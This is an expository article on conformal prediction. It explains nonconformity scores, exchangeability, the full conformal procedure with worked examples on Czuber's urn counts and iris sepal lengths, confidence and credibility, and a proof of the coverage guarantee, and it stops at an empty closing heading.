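# Conformal prediction: from nonconformity scores to prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

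## What a prediction set promises and what it assumes

Conformal prediction is a method for stating how far one can trust a prediction. It starts from any predictive model, such as a neural network or a fitted line, and returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The user picks an error rate in advance, say 10%, and the sets miss the correct answer at most that often. The guarantee does not depend on how good the model is, and it needs only a fairly weak assumption about the data. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published the first version in 1998, and the method has since spread through statistics and machine learning.

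### From one answer to a set

Most prediction programs give one answer. *Machine learning* (Gammerman, 2025), the text of a 1996 lecture, describes programs that diagnosed abdominal pain from the records of 6,387 patients in Scotland, using 135 yes-or-no symptoms and nine possible diseases. The best program named the right disease for 74% of new patients, compared with 76% for consultants and 61% for junior doctors. That 74% is an average over all patients, so it doesn't distinguish a clear case of appendicitis from a patient whose symptoms fit three diseases equally well.

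Many models attach a number to each answer. A neural network that classifies images, for example, usually gives every label a value between 0 and 1, which people read as a probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that these values are not guaranteed to be accurate. A model that has fitted its training data too closely can give 0.95 to answers that are right far less than 95% of the time.

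A prediction set offers something firmer. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, give the sets for one patient with acute abdominal pain, again with nine possible diagnoses:

| Confidence level | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 90% | dyspepsia |
| 95% | dyspepsia, cholecystitis |
| 99% | dyspepsia, cholecystitis, appendicitis, pancreatitis, non-specific abdominal pain |

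The patient had dyspepsia. The table shows a doctor that dyspepsia ranks first, that cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) ranks second, and that the method rules out the other four diseases, including a perforated ulcer, even at 99% confidence.

When the answer is a number, the prediction set is usually an interval. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) illustrates this with counts from 1900. In each round, Emanuel Czuber's students drew a ball from an urn of six 100 times, replacing it after each draw, and counted how often ball number 1 came up. Their first 19 counts average about 16.5, which is a sensible guess for the 20th but doesn't show whether a count of 12 or 25 would be surprising. A formula Ronald Fisher published in 1935, which is not a conformal method, gives a 95% prediction interval of 10 to 23, and the 20th count was 16.

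### The terms of the promise

An *example* is a pair (x, y) of *features* x, such as a patient's symptoms or the pixels of an image, and a *label* y, which we want to predict from the features. We have n labelled examples, (X_1, Y_1) to (X_n, Y_n), and the features X_{n+1} of a new example whose label Y_{n+1} is unknown. The method returns a set of labels for the new example, called the *prediction set* C(X_{n+1}). This set also depends on the n labelled examples, although the notation omits them.

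The user chooses an *error level* α between 0 and 1, and 1−α is the *confidence level*. The promise is

P(Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1})) ≥ 1 − α.

*Coverage*, the probability on the left, is the chance that the set contains the true label. With α = 0.1, it must be at least 90%.

The probability in this formula averages over both the labelled examples and the new example, since all of them are random. Statisticians call this *marginal coverage*. It can be pictured as a repeated experiment in which each round collects a fresh dataset and a fresh new example, builds the set, and checks whether it contains the label. In a thousand rounds at α = 0.1, the set should contain the true label in about 900 rounds or more. Gammerman and Vovk give this reading and concede that it is somewhat artificial, since nobody collects a new training set for every prediction. The 90% describes the procedure rather than any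 one set it produces, as with the confidence intervals that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1937. The formula does not guarantee coverage for one group of patients or for one particular x, which is a stronger requirement called *conditional coverage*.

### Validity and efficiency

A method with this guarantee is called *valid*. Validity alone does not make a method useful. A program that lists all nine diseases for every patient is never wrong, so it is valid at every confidence level, but it is useless to a doctor. A program can even achieve exactly 90% coverage while ignoring the patient, by returning all nine diseases with probability 0.9 and an empty set otherwise.

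Prediction sets should also be judged by their *efficiency*, meaning how small and therefore how informative they are at a given coverage. For classification, one can count the sets that hold more than one label; for numerical predictions, one can measure the average width of the intervals. Gammerman and Vovk ran a conformal predictor on 9,298 handwritten digits at a confidence level of 97.5%. About 250 of the sets missed the true digit, close to the permitted 2.5%, and only about 300 held more than one digit. A program that always returned all ten digits would have made no errors, but its sets would have given no information about which digit was written.

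Conformal prediction sets are automatically valid, but they are not necessarily small (efficient). Their size depends on the underlying model and on the nonconformity score, which measures how unusual an example is compared with the rest of the data. Angelopoulos and Bates observe that if the score is random noise, the set is a random selection of labels just large enough to reach the guaranteed coverage. A poor model also gives large sets, which in regression may be infinite. This is desirable because users can tell from a large set that the model is uncertain about the case. Raising the confidence level by choosing a smaller α can add labels to the set but never remove them, as the table above shows.

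The division lets an analyst build doubtful beliefs about the data into the model. If those beliefs turn out wrong, the prediction sets grow but keep their coverage. Shafer and Vovk connect this with the statistician John Tukey's advice to secure validity under weak assumptions first, then seek efficiency under stronger ones.

### The assumption about the data

The usual assumption in machine learning is that examples are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), which means that each is drawn from the same unknown distribution and no draw affects another. Conformal prediction needs only the weaker assumption that the examples are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Formally, Z_1, …, Z_N are exchangeable if shuffling them by any fixed permutation leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

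I.i.d. examples are exchangeable. If the draws are independent and each has distribution Q, the probability that Z_1 falls in a set A_1, Z_2 in A_2, and so on up to Z_N in A_N is the product Q(A_1) × Q(A_2) × … × Q(A_N). Changing the order of the factors doesn't change the product, so every reordering of the variables has the same joint distribution.

Exchangeable data need not be independent, as drawing without replacement shows. If five tiles numbered 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7 are drawn from a bag one at a time, the first is a 7 with probability 2/5. If it is, only one 7 remains among four tiles, and the probability that the second is a 7 drops to 1/4, so the draws are not independent. Yet all 30 distinct orderings of the five numbers are equally probable. For example, drawing a 7 and then a 3 has probability 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/10, and drawing a 3 and then a 7 has probability 1/5 × 2/4 = 1/10. The same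 reasoning applies to shuffling a finite archive of records and predicting some of them from the others. The digit experiment used a random order of images because shuffling makes a fixed collection exchangeable.

Mixing i.i.d. sequences can also create dependence without losing exchangeability. Shafer and Vovk in effect mix two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1. If we pick a coin at random and toss it twice, heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability 0.09, so order doesn't matter. But the tosses are dependent, because the first is a clue to which coin we picked, and two equal results have probability 0.82. Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence is such a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, though finite ones, like the tiles, need not be.

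Exchangeability excludes any drift or trend that makes the new example differ systematically from the old ones. If a hospital changes its scanner between the labelled examples and the new one, the orderings of the examples are no longer equally probable, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

Conformal prediction uses p-values to turn this assumption into prediction sets. A *p-value* is the probability, if a given hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A test that rejects a hypothesis whenever the p-value is at most 0.05 will reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time. Conformal prediction tests each possible label as a hypothesis, and the prediction set contains the labels it does not reject.

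The *τ-quantile* of a list is the smallest value such that at least a fraction τ of the entries are less than or equal to it. For example, the 0.5-quantile of the list 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2, because three of the five entries are 2 or less and only two are 1 or less.

### How other intervals earn their coverage

Fisher's interval for the 20th count comes from a *parametric* method, one that assumes the data follow a particular family of distributions. Given n old values with average m and standard deviation s, the interval is m ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n), where t comes from a table for the chosen confidence level. The coverage is exactly 95% for every n from 2 upwards if the values come independently from a normal distribution (the bell curve), as Czuber's counts nearly do. The formula doesn't guarantee this coverage for data of another shape.

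We can instead predict, without assuming a bell curve, that the 20th count will lie between the smallest and largest of the first 19, which here means from 10 to 22. If the 20 counts are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the lowest, so the new one falls below the other 19 with probability at most 1/20. It also falls above them with probability at most 1/20, so the coverage is at least 90%, whatever the distribution. Conformal prediction extends this kind of reasoning to examples with features and to arbitrary models.

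Modern machine learning still uses parametric assumptions. A common approach is to train a network to output a mean and a spread for each x, assuming that the labels follow a bell curve around each prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this assumption is usually known to be false, and that the estimated spread may then be unreliable even with infinite data.

A *Bayesian* interval needs a model and a prior, a distribution over the model's unknown quantities that the analyst writes down before seeing the data. To test the effect of a bad prior, Gammerman and Vovk simulated labels as a weighted sum of five features plus normally distributed noise, for ten random choices of the weights, each with 100 training and 100 test examples. Under the correct prior, conformal and Bayesian intervals both kept their coverage and were about equally wide, even though conformal prediction assumes less.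 They then gave both methods a prior under which the weights were typically a hundredth of their real size. The Bayesian intervals hardly changed in width, but the 90% intervals now contained only about 15% of the labels. The conformal intervals kept their coverage and grew wider. A prior wrong by a factor of 100 is an extreme case, and more training data would gradually have outweighed it. But a user can see that a conformal interval is wide, while the faulty Bayesian intervals looked as good as the correct ones.

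Other guarantees are *asymptotic*, meaning they describe what happens as n grows without limit. Quantile regression, for example, fits the 5% and 95% quantiles of the label at each x, and the interval between them would have 90% coverage if both fits were perfect. Under suitable conditions the fits converge to the true quantiles as n grows, but that doesn't establish whether 500 examples are enough. The conformal guarantee holds at every n, but it is unhelpful when n is very small. With fewer than 19 labelled examples, a 95% set contains every label.

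Learning theory had already produced bounds on the probability of error that hold for any distribution. According to Gammerman and Vovk, some of the tightest of these exceed 1 even on fairly clean data, which makes them uninformative because no probability can be greater than 1.

The term *distribution-free* can be slightly misleading, because the conformal guarantee assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution but still requires exchangeability. Gammerman and Vovk call the i.i.d. assumption strong, though much weaker than a parametric model. The weaker assumption also supports fewer conclusions. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that statisticians who assume a smooth distribution can often estimate the average label at each x as well. Some questions of that kind have no useful answer under exchangeability alone.

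### Origins

The method grew out of dissatisfaction with support vector machines, a successful type of classifier in the 1990s. These draw a boundary between two classes, and only the examples closest to it, the support vectors, determine its position. In the 1996 lecture Gammerman complained that this gives a black-and-white picture and asked for the classifier to show uncertainty near the boundary. Vapnik had proved a bound on the probability of error, but it involved an average over the unknown distribution, so nobody could compute it from the data.

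In *Learning by Transduction* (1998), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik found a way around this. They fitted the support vector machine twice, once with each of the two possible labels for the new example. If the new example became a support vector under only one label, they predicted the other. Their confidence was higher when the rejected fit had fewer support vectors. In a test on handwritten 2s and 7s, this procedure made 5 errors in 100, while the ordinary machine made 1. They therefore kept the ordinary machine's predictions and used the new procedure only to attach a confidence to them.

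Vovk (2020), in *Cross-conformal e-prediction*, explains that this first version used what statisticians now call e-values, non-negative quantities that average at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. P-values later replaced e-values, largely because they give prediction sets a simple guarantee, an error probability of at most α. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, a variant that needs much less computation. The first book on the subject, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* by Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, appeared in 2005. The second edition, Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer (2022), adds chapters on predicting whole distributions instead of sets, testing whether data are i.i.d., and protecting algorithms when the distribution changes.

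Parts of the idea date from the 1940s. Samuel Wilks constructed intervals like the smallest-to-largest rule above in 1941, calling them tolerance regions. Abraham Wald extended them to several dimensions in 1943, and Tukey to regions of any shape in 1947. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) traces this history and reports that Tukey's regions are a special case of the original conformal procedure. Rank tests, which Henry Mann, Donald Whitney and others developed in the 1940s, also use only the order of the values to compare samples.

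For years, Gammerman, Vovk and their students and collaborators did most of the work. Statisticians became more interested later, and Angelopoulos and colleagues single out a 2018 paper by Jing Lei, Max G'Sell, Alessandro Rinaldo, Ryan Tibshirani and Larry Wasserman as seminal. A reason they give for the current interest is that direct mathematical analysis of modern learning algorithms has mostly been too difficult, and conformal prediction provides a guarantee without it.

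## Testing each candidate label against the training data

*Full conformal prediction*, the original form of the method, pairs the new example with every possible label, called a *candidate label*, in turn. It adds each pair to the labelled examples and measures how strange the pair looks among them. The prediction set consists of the candidate labels whose pairs do not look too strange.

### Scoring how strange an example looks

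A *nonconformity score* is a function s that takes an example (x, y) and a dataset D and returns a number, s((x, y); D). The larger the number, the stranger the example looks beside the data in D. Most scores start from an ordinary prediction method, the *underlying algorithm*. If f(x; D) is the algorithm's prediction for features x after training on D, a natural score for numerical labels is the size of the error:

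s((x, y); D) = |y − f(x; D)|.

The score s((x, y); D) must stay the same however we shuffle the examples in D. An average and a line fitted by least squares both meet this requirement. A model that gives extra weight to the latest examples does not, nor does a neural network that always trains on the examples in the order listed. Shafer and Vovk mention that some implementations of support vector machines also depend on the order, and that randomly shuffling the examples beforehand fixes this.

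The score must not depend on the order of the examples, so that the scores are exchangeable whenever the data are. If every ordering of the examples is equally probable, every ordering of the scores is too. The new example is therefore no more likely than any other to have the largest score.

The guarantee does not strictly require a score that ignores the order of the examples, as Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. Without this requirement, one would compute the last example's score for every possible ordering of the labelled examples and the new one, then compare the results. With 24 labelled examples and one new one, there are about 1.6 × 10^25 orderings. When the score ignores order, it depends only on which example comes last, so 25 scores are enough.

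*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) points out that a score of 3.2 does not show whether an example is unusual until we compare it with the scores of the other examples. Since the procedure uses only these comparisons, any change that preserves the ranking of the scores leaves the prediction set unchanged. Squaring the error |y − f(x; D)| therefore has no effect on the set, but predicting with the median instead of the average can change the ranking and therefore the set.

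### The procedure

Choose an error level α and a score s. Then, for each candidate label y:

1. Add (x_{n+1}, y) to the n labelled examples, which gives a completed dataset D^y of n+1 examples.
2. Score all n+1 examples against D^y. For the labelled examples this gives S_i = s((x_i, y_i); D^y), and for the new one S_{n+1} = s((x_{n+1}, y); D^y).
3. Compute p(y) = (1 + number of i ≤ n with S_i ≥ S_{n+1}) / (n+1).
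4. Keep y if p(y) > α.

The *conformal p-value* p(y) is the share of the n+1 examples that are at least as strange as the new example with label y. The 1 in the numerator counts the new example itself. The p-value is near 1 when the new example with that label fits in as well as any other, and near 0 when almost none of the other examples are as strange.

Many authors describe step 4 as a test of the hypothesis that the true label is y. Tibshirani and colleagues instead describe it as a test of whether the completed dataset is exchangeable, which fits the usual definition of a statistical hypothesis more closely. Both descriptions lead to the same set. If the data are exchangeable and y is the true label, the completed dataset is exchangeable, and the test rejects y with probability at most α. The set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, as the next section proves.

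We can also write the rule with a threshold on the scores. Let k be (n+1)(1−α), rounded up to a whole number. The procedure keeps y exactly when

S_{n+1} ≤ the k-th smallest of S_1, …, S_{n+1}.

The rules agree because p(y) > α means that more than α(n+1) of the scores are at least S_{n+1}, so fewer than (1−α)(n+1) are smaller. The number of smaller scores is an integer, so it is at most k−1, which is equivalent to S_{n+1} being no larger than the k-th smallest score.

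Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the comparison gives the same result if we use the k-th smallest of the n old scores, leaving out the new one. When k is larger than n, no such score exists and the threshold is infinite. Many papers state the rule this way and call the threshold the *conformal quantile*. In full conformal prediction, the threshold depends on the candidate y, because changing y changes the completed dataset and so can change all the scores.

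### Why the new example joins the data before scoring

Training the model once, on the n labelled examples, and comparing its errors on them with its error on the new example would be simpler, but would not give the promised coverage. A model usually fits the examples it was trained on better than examples it has not seen, so its errors on the n examples are too small for a fair comparison.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model memorises its training data, so its error on every labelled example is 0. The threshold would also be 0, and the interval would contain only the model's prediction, which would hardly ever equal the true number.

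The model also trains on the candidate (x_{n+1}, y), so the memorising model has an error of 0 on it as well, whatever y is. Every candidate therefore gets a p-value of 1, and the prediction set contains every number. This set meets the coverage guarantee but is useless. A better score for such a model would compare each example's label with the prediction of a model trained on all the other examples, so that no label influences its own prediction.

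For most candidates, the model trains on a completed dataset that contains a false label. This can make the prediction sets larger or smaller, but the coverage guarantee still holds. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, whether the set contains the true label depends only on the scores computed when the candidate y is the true label. The procedure tests the other candidates only because the true label is unknown.

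In principle, this procedure requires retraining the model for every candidate label. The computation may be tolerable for nine diagnoses, but a numerical label has infinitely many candidates, so the procedure needs a shortcut. In the next example, a little algebra is enough.

### Predicting the 20th count

The 19 counts from Czuber's urn experiment, in increasing order, were 10, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15, 15, 17 (five times), 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 22 and 22, which add up to 314. Each example is a single number with no features. Shafer and Vovk score each number by its distance from the average of all 20 numbers, the 19 counts and the candidate.

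For a candidate z the average is (314 + z)/20. The candidate's own score is therefore |314 − 19z|/20, and the score of an old count z_i is |314 + z − 20z_i|/20. Here are the results for a few candidates:

| Candidate | Average of all 20 | Candidate's score | Old counts that score at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16.15 | 7.15 | none | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 10 | 16.20 | 6.20 | the 10 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
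| 16 | 16.50 | 0.50 | all 19 | 20/20 = 1 |
| 23 | 16.85 | 6.15 | the 10 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 24 | 16.90 | 7.10 | none | 1/20 = 0.05 |

At α = 0.05 the set keeps 10 and 23 and drops 9 and 24, whose p-values equal α but do not exceed it. To find the exact limits, we use the threshold form. With n = 19, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so a candidate stays if its score is no larger than the largest of the 19 old scores. The largest old score belongs to either the smallest count, 10, or the largest, 22. The condition is

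|314 − 19z| ≤ max(|114 + z|, |z − 126|),

and its solution is 10 ≤ z ≤ 214/9, or about 23.8. Since a count is a whole number, the 95% set runs from 10 to 23. The 20th count was 16.

The upper limit is above 22, the largest count so far, because a high candidate pulls the average towards itself. This makes the old count of 10 look stranger, and the procedure drops the candidate only if it is stranger still.

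Fisher's formula, which assumes a normal distribution, gives an interval from about 9.4 to 23.7, which contains the same whole numbers as the conformal set. (Shafer and Vovk print 9.55 to 23.51, which omits the factor √(20/19) in their statement of the formula.) Shafer and Vovk conclude that assuming only exchangeability, rather than normality, makes the prediction no less precise here. They add that the average, which their score uses, is a particularly good estimator for normal data, and Czuber's counts are close to normal.

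The agreement is also partly luck, because with only 19 old counts, the 95% set depends on the most extreme one. If the lowest count had been 5 instead of 10, the conformal set would have run from 5 to 28, whereas Fisher's interval would have run only from 8 to 24. Larger samples reduce this dependence because the threshold is no longer the most extreme score.

We could also have measured each count's distance from the average of the other 19 counts. That distance is always 20/19 times the distance from the average of all 20, so the ranking and the prediction set would be the same.

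### Classifying an iris flower

The other worked example uses a feature to predict one of two labels. In the 1930s Edgar Anderson measured 50 plants from each of two iris species, *setosa* and *versicolor*. Shafer and Vovk draw 25 of the 100 plants at random and use only the length of the sepals, the leaf-like parts around the petals, as a feature. They know the species of 24 plants and want to predict the species of the 25th, whose sepal length is 6.8. That is the longest sepal in the sample, and versicolor sepals are usually longer than setosa sepals, so almost any method would predict versicolor, but it is less obvious how confident the prediction should be.

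Their score compares an example with its nearest neighbours:

score = (distance to the nearest other plant of the same species) / (distance to the nearest plant of the other species).

The score is small for a plant surrounded by its own species and large for one surrounded by the other species. If both distances are 0, the score is 0. If only the distance in the denominator is 0, the score is infinite.

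The plant nearest to the new one is a versicolor with sepal length 6.7, at a distance of 0.1. The nearest setosa has sepal length 5.5, at a distance of 1.3. If we provisionally call the new plant setosa, its score is 1.3/0.1 = 13. If we call it versicolor, its score is 0.1/1.3, or about 0.077. These are the scores of all 25 plants under each candidate:

| Sepal length | Species | Score if the new plant is setosa | Score if the new plant is versicolor |
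|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 (new) | unknown | 13 | 0.077 |
| 5.0 | versicolor | ∞ | ∞ |
| 4.9 | setosa | 1 | 1 |
| 5.5 | setosa | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5.7 | versicolor | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6.2 | versicolor | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 5.9 | versicolor | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6.4 | versicolor | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 17 other plants | both | 0 | 0 |

For setosa, we count the scores of 13 or more. Only the new plant and the versicolor with sepal length 5.0 have scores that high. That versicolor's score is infinite because some setosa plants have exactly the same sepal length. So p(setosa) = 2/25 = 0.08.

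For versicolor, we count the scores of 0.077 or more. The new plant and the seven plants listed below it qualify, so p(versicolor) = 8/25 = 0.32.

The candidate label also affects the scores of old plants. The versicolor with sepal length 6.4 has another versicolor 0.2 away. If the new plant is labelled setosa, the nearest setosa is the new plant, 0.4 away, and the old plant's score is 0.2/0.4 = 0.50. If the new plant is labelled versicolor, the nearest setosa is 0.9 away, and the score falls to 0.2/0.9 = 0.22.

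From the two p-values we can read off the prediction set at any error level:

- At α = 0.05 the set is {setosa, versicolor}, since both p-values exceed 0.05.
- At α = 0.08 it is {versicolor}, since p(setosa) equals 0.08 but does not exceed it.
- At α = 1/3 it is empty, since both p-values are below 1/3.

The plant was a versicolor, so the sets at 95% and 92% confidence were right and the one at 67% was wrong.

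### Confidence and credibility

For classification, Gammerman and Vovk summarise all of these sets in a prediction and two numbers. The prediction is the label with the largest p-value. The *confidence* is the highest confidence level at which the set contains no more than one label, and it equals one minus the second-largest p-value. The *credibility* is the smallest α at which the set is empty, and it equals the largest p-value. (Shafer and Vovk's tutorial has "largest" instead of "smallest" in this definition, which must be a slip, because the set stays empty for every larger α.)

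For the iris, the prediction is versicolor with a confidence of 1 − 0.08 = 92% and a credibility of 32%. For the patient with abdominal pain in the previous section, the p-values are 80.56% for dyspepsia, 5.72% for cholecystitis, 2.83% for non-specific pain, and lower for the other six diseases. The prediction is dyspepsia, with a confidence of 94.28% and a credibility of 80.56%.

High confidence means that all the alternatives to the predicted label look strange, but the predicted label may look strange too. Credibility shows whether it does. Gammerman and Vovk give an example from a collection of handwritten digits, where they trained a support vector machine on 7,291 images and tested it on others. For one image of a 6, the p-value was 100% for the digit 6 and at most 0.11% for every other digit. The prediction was right, with a confidence of 99.89% and a credibility of 100%.

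For another image of a 6, the largest p-value was only 1.43%, for the digit 4, and the next was 1.07%, for the digit 2. The prediction was therefore 4, with a confidence of 98.93%. This prediction is wrong despite its high confidence, and its credibility of only 1.43% shows that 4 was almost as implausible as the other digits. At 95% confidence the prediction set is empty, and at 99% it is {2, 4}. The true digit, 6, had a p-value of 0.38%, so the set includes it only at confidence levels above 99.62%.

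Low credibility can mean that the new example is unlike the training data. Gammerman and Vovk give the example of a letter shown to a program that has seen only digits. An oddly written digit would have the same effect. Low credibility can also mean that the training data are not exchangeable. If all the examples are exchangeable, low credibility is rare, because the credibility is at least as large as the p-value of the true label and is therefore 1% or less with probability at most 1%. Gammerman and Vovk suggest trusting a prediction when the confidence is close to 100% and the credibility is not low, say at least 5%.

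Some systems use low credibility as a warning. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025) describes Prom, a system that uses the p-value of the predicted class as its credibility score. Prom computes a second score from the number of labels in the prediction set, and it flags an input as unlike the training data when both scores are below the chosen level. The paper calls the second score "confidence", but it is different from the confidence defined above.

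Credibility depends on the score, so a low value does not always mean that the example is unusual. The iris has a credibility of only 32%, which Shafer and Vovk attribute to how the nearest-neighbour ratio treats exact matches. Of the 25 plants, 17 have exactly the same sepal length as another plant of their species, which gives them a score of 0. No other plant has a sepal length of 6.8, so the new plant cannot score 0 under either label. Its low credibility comes more from the lack of an exact match than from its unusually long sepals.

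Confidence in this sense is not very useful for numerical labels, because neighbouring numbers have nearly the same p-value. In Czuber's data, 16 and 17 both have a p-value of 1, so the confidence in either is 0. In regression, it is better to report intervals at a few chosen levels.

### One label, several labels or none

In *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016), Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues call a set with one label the ideal case, a set with several labels inefficient, and an empty set "superefficient". The last term refers only to the set's size. An empty set is always an error because it cannot contain the example's true label.

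The labels in a prediction set are not necessarily equally likely. A user can tell from the p-values, or from the sets for other error levels, which label would be dropped first as the allowed error rate rises. In the patient's 95% set, that label is cholecystitis.

Authors disagree somewhat about what an empty set means. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which adds conformal prediction to a support vector machine, treats it as a sign that the input is too unusual to belong to any of the classes. Gammerman and Vovk also call it a warning that the example is unusual. This reading is reasonable when α is small, as in the digit example, but much weaker when α is large compared with the model's error rate.

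Suppose the label with the largest p-value is correct for 98% of new examples, and the sets miss the true label about 10% of the time, as an α of 10% allows. A nonempty set always contains the label with the largest p-value, so it can miss the true label only in the 2% of cases where that label is wrong. The other errors, about 8% of all examples, must be empty sets. Most of these examples may be only a little stranger than average. The user should then look at a smaller α, which may well give the same examples sets with one label. Gammerman and Vovk give similar advice and warn against concentrating on a single confidence level.

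Empty sets and sets containing every label also show why a confidence level is not the probability that a particular set is right. For the iris, the 95% set is certain to be right because it contains both species, and the 67% set is certain to be wrong because it is empty. In Shafer and Vovk's betting terms, one can safely offer odds of 19 to 1 before seeing the data that a 95% set will contain the true label, but may want to withdraw the offer after seeing the set.

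The confidence of a single prediction has a similar limit. If a prediction has a confidence of at least 99% and is wrong, then the p-value of the true label was at most 1%, which happens with probability at most 1%. So at most 1% of all predictions are both wrong and made with at least 99% confidence. The error rate among only the predictions that reach 99% confidence can be higher. If one prediction in ten reaches it, the bound allows up to a tenth of those to be wrong.

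### How the error level and the number of examples limit the set

The p-values do not depend on α, which is used only as the cut-off in the last step. Lowering α therefore never removes a label, and the sets are *nested*, meaning that each set is contained in every set at a higher confidence level. In Czuber's data, the counts 12 and 21 have a p-value of 0.30, 11 and 22 have 0.20, and 10 and 23 have 0.10. The set runs from 12 to 21 at 80% confidence, from 11 to 22 at 90%, and from 10 to 23 at 95%.

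At 96% confidence, the prediction set contains every number. The calculation of a conformal p-value includes the new example itself, so the p-value is never below 1/(n+1), which is 0.05 for 19 old examples. If α is smaller than this, as it is here at 0.04, no candidate can be excluded, however badly it fits the data. *Approximate full-conformal multi-task regression with reproducing kernels* (2026) states that α cannot usefully be lower than 1/(n+1).

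A 90% set needs at least 9 labelled examples before it can exclude any label, a 95% set needs 19, and a 99% set needs 99. With the 24 labelled plants in the iris sample, no species can be ruled out at a confidence level above 96%. With 7,291 training digits, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.014%, which appears as 0.01% in Gammerman and Vovk's results, so no prediction can have a confidence above 99.986%.

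These numbers are minimums for any choice of score. At the minimum, the procedure excludes a candidate only if it is stranger than every labelled example. If 18 labelled examples and a new one are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new one is the strangest with probability 1/19, which is more than 5%. Excluding the strangest candidate would then miss the true label too often.

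## Why the sets contain the true label as often as promised

The coverage guarantee comes from a fact about shuffling. If we shuffle n+1 different numbers into a row, the last one is the largest with probability 1/(n+1), because each number is equally likely to come last. In the proof, we show that the nonconformity scores behave like these shuffled numbers, and that the prediction set misses the true label only when the new example's score is among the largest.

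### The proof

The set contains the true label Y_{n+1} exactly when the procedure keeps that label as a candidate, which means when p(Y_{n+1}) > α. The results for the other candidates affect the size of the set but not whether it contains the true label. So we only have to prove that

P(p(Y_{n+1}) ≤ α) ≤ α.

When the candidate is the true label, the completed dataset consists of n+1 real examples. Z_i denotes the example (X_i, Y_i), D denotes the list Z_1, …, Z_{n+1}, and S_i = s(Z_i; D) denotes the score of Z_i.

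To see why these scores are exchangeable, suppose we swap the second and fifth examples in D. The score doesn't depend on the order of D, so each example keeps its score, and the second and fifth scores swap places. In the same way, any reordering of the examples reorders their scores to match. Since the data are exchangeable, the reordered dataset has the same distribution as the original, so the scores computed from it have the same joint distribution as the original scores. Every reordering of S_1, …, S_{n+1} therefore has the same joint distribution.

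Suppose first that no two scores are equal, and rank the examples from the strangest (1) to the least strange (n+1). Because the scores are exchangeable, the new example is equally likely to have any of the n+1 ranks. If its rank is r, then r examples, including itself, are at least as strange as it is, so its p-value is r/(n+1). This is at most α only if r ≤ α(n+1). At most α(n+1) ranks satisfy this, and each has probability 1/(n+1), so the probability that the p-value is at most α is itself at most α.

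To allow for ties, let p_i be the share of all n+1 scores that are at least S_i, so that p_{n+1} is the conformal p-value of the true label. Among the examples with p_i ≤ α, let example j be one with the smallest score. Every example in this group has a score of at least S_j and is therefore counted in p_j, so the group has at most (n+1)p_j ≤ α(n+1) members. Its expected size is the sum of the n+1 probabilities P(p_i ≤ α), which are equal by exchangeability. The sum is at most α(n+1), so each probability, including P(p_{n+1} ≤ α), is at most α.

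Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, describe the same idea in terms of a *bag*, an unordered collection that may contain repeats. If we know which n+1 examples are in the bag but not the order in which they arrived, then under exchangeability the new example is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance of a miss is at most α for every possible bag. The person making the prediction instead knows which n examples came first. Given those examples, the chance of a miss may be above or below α, and the proof bounds only its average.

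### A check with five numbers

We can verify the result by hand with n = 4 and α = 0.2. Suppose the examples are the numbers 1, 4, 6, 9 and 15 in random order, and each number's score is its distance from their average, which is 7. We see the first four numbers and predict the last one.

| Last number | Its score | Scores at least as high | p-value | Does the set contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
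| 1 | 6 | 8, 6 | 0.4 | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 8, 6, 3 | 0.6 | yes |
| 6 | 1 | all five | 1.0 | yes |
| 9 | 2 | 8, 6, 3, 2 | 0.8 | yes |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 0.2 | no |

The five numbers have 120 orderings, and each number comes last in 24 of them. The set misses the true label only when the 15 comes last, which happens in exactly 20% of the orderings.

The table uses only the p-value of the number that came last, which is enough to count the misses. To find the whole set, we would also have to test the other candidates. When the labelled numbers are 1, 4, 6 and 9, for instance, the set runs from about −1.7 to 11.7, which leaves out the 15.

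### The same result as a permutation test

Long before conformal prediction, statisticians used this reasoning in the *permutation test*, which checks whether a list of observations is exchangeable. We choose a number T that we can calculate from an ordered list, and calculate it for every possible ordering of the observations, including the actual one. The p-value is the share of orderings whose T is at least as large as that of the actual ordering. If the data are exchangeable, the actual ordering is no more likely than any other to be among the 5% with the largest T, so the p-value is 0.05 or less with probability at most 5%.

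Angelopoulos and colleagues obtain the conformal p-value by letting T be the score of whichever example comes last:

T(z_1, …, z_{n+1}) = s(z_{n+1}; (z_1, …, z_{n+1})).

There are (n+1)! orderings, and each example comes last in n! of them. As the score ignores order, all n! of these orderings give the same T. The share of orderings with a T at least as large as the actual one is therefore

n! × (number of i with S_i ≥ S_{n+1}) / (n+1)! = (number of i with S_i ≥ S_{n+1}) / (n+1),

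which is the conformal p-value. Most permutation tests have too many orderings to go through, so statisticians usually try a random sample of them, which conformal prediction doesn't need.

### Breaking the conditions

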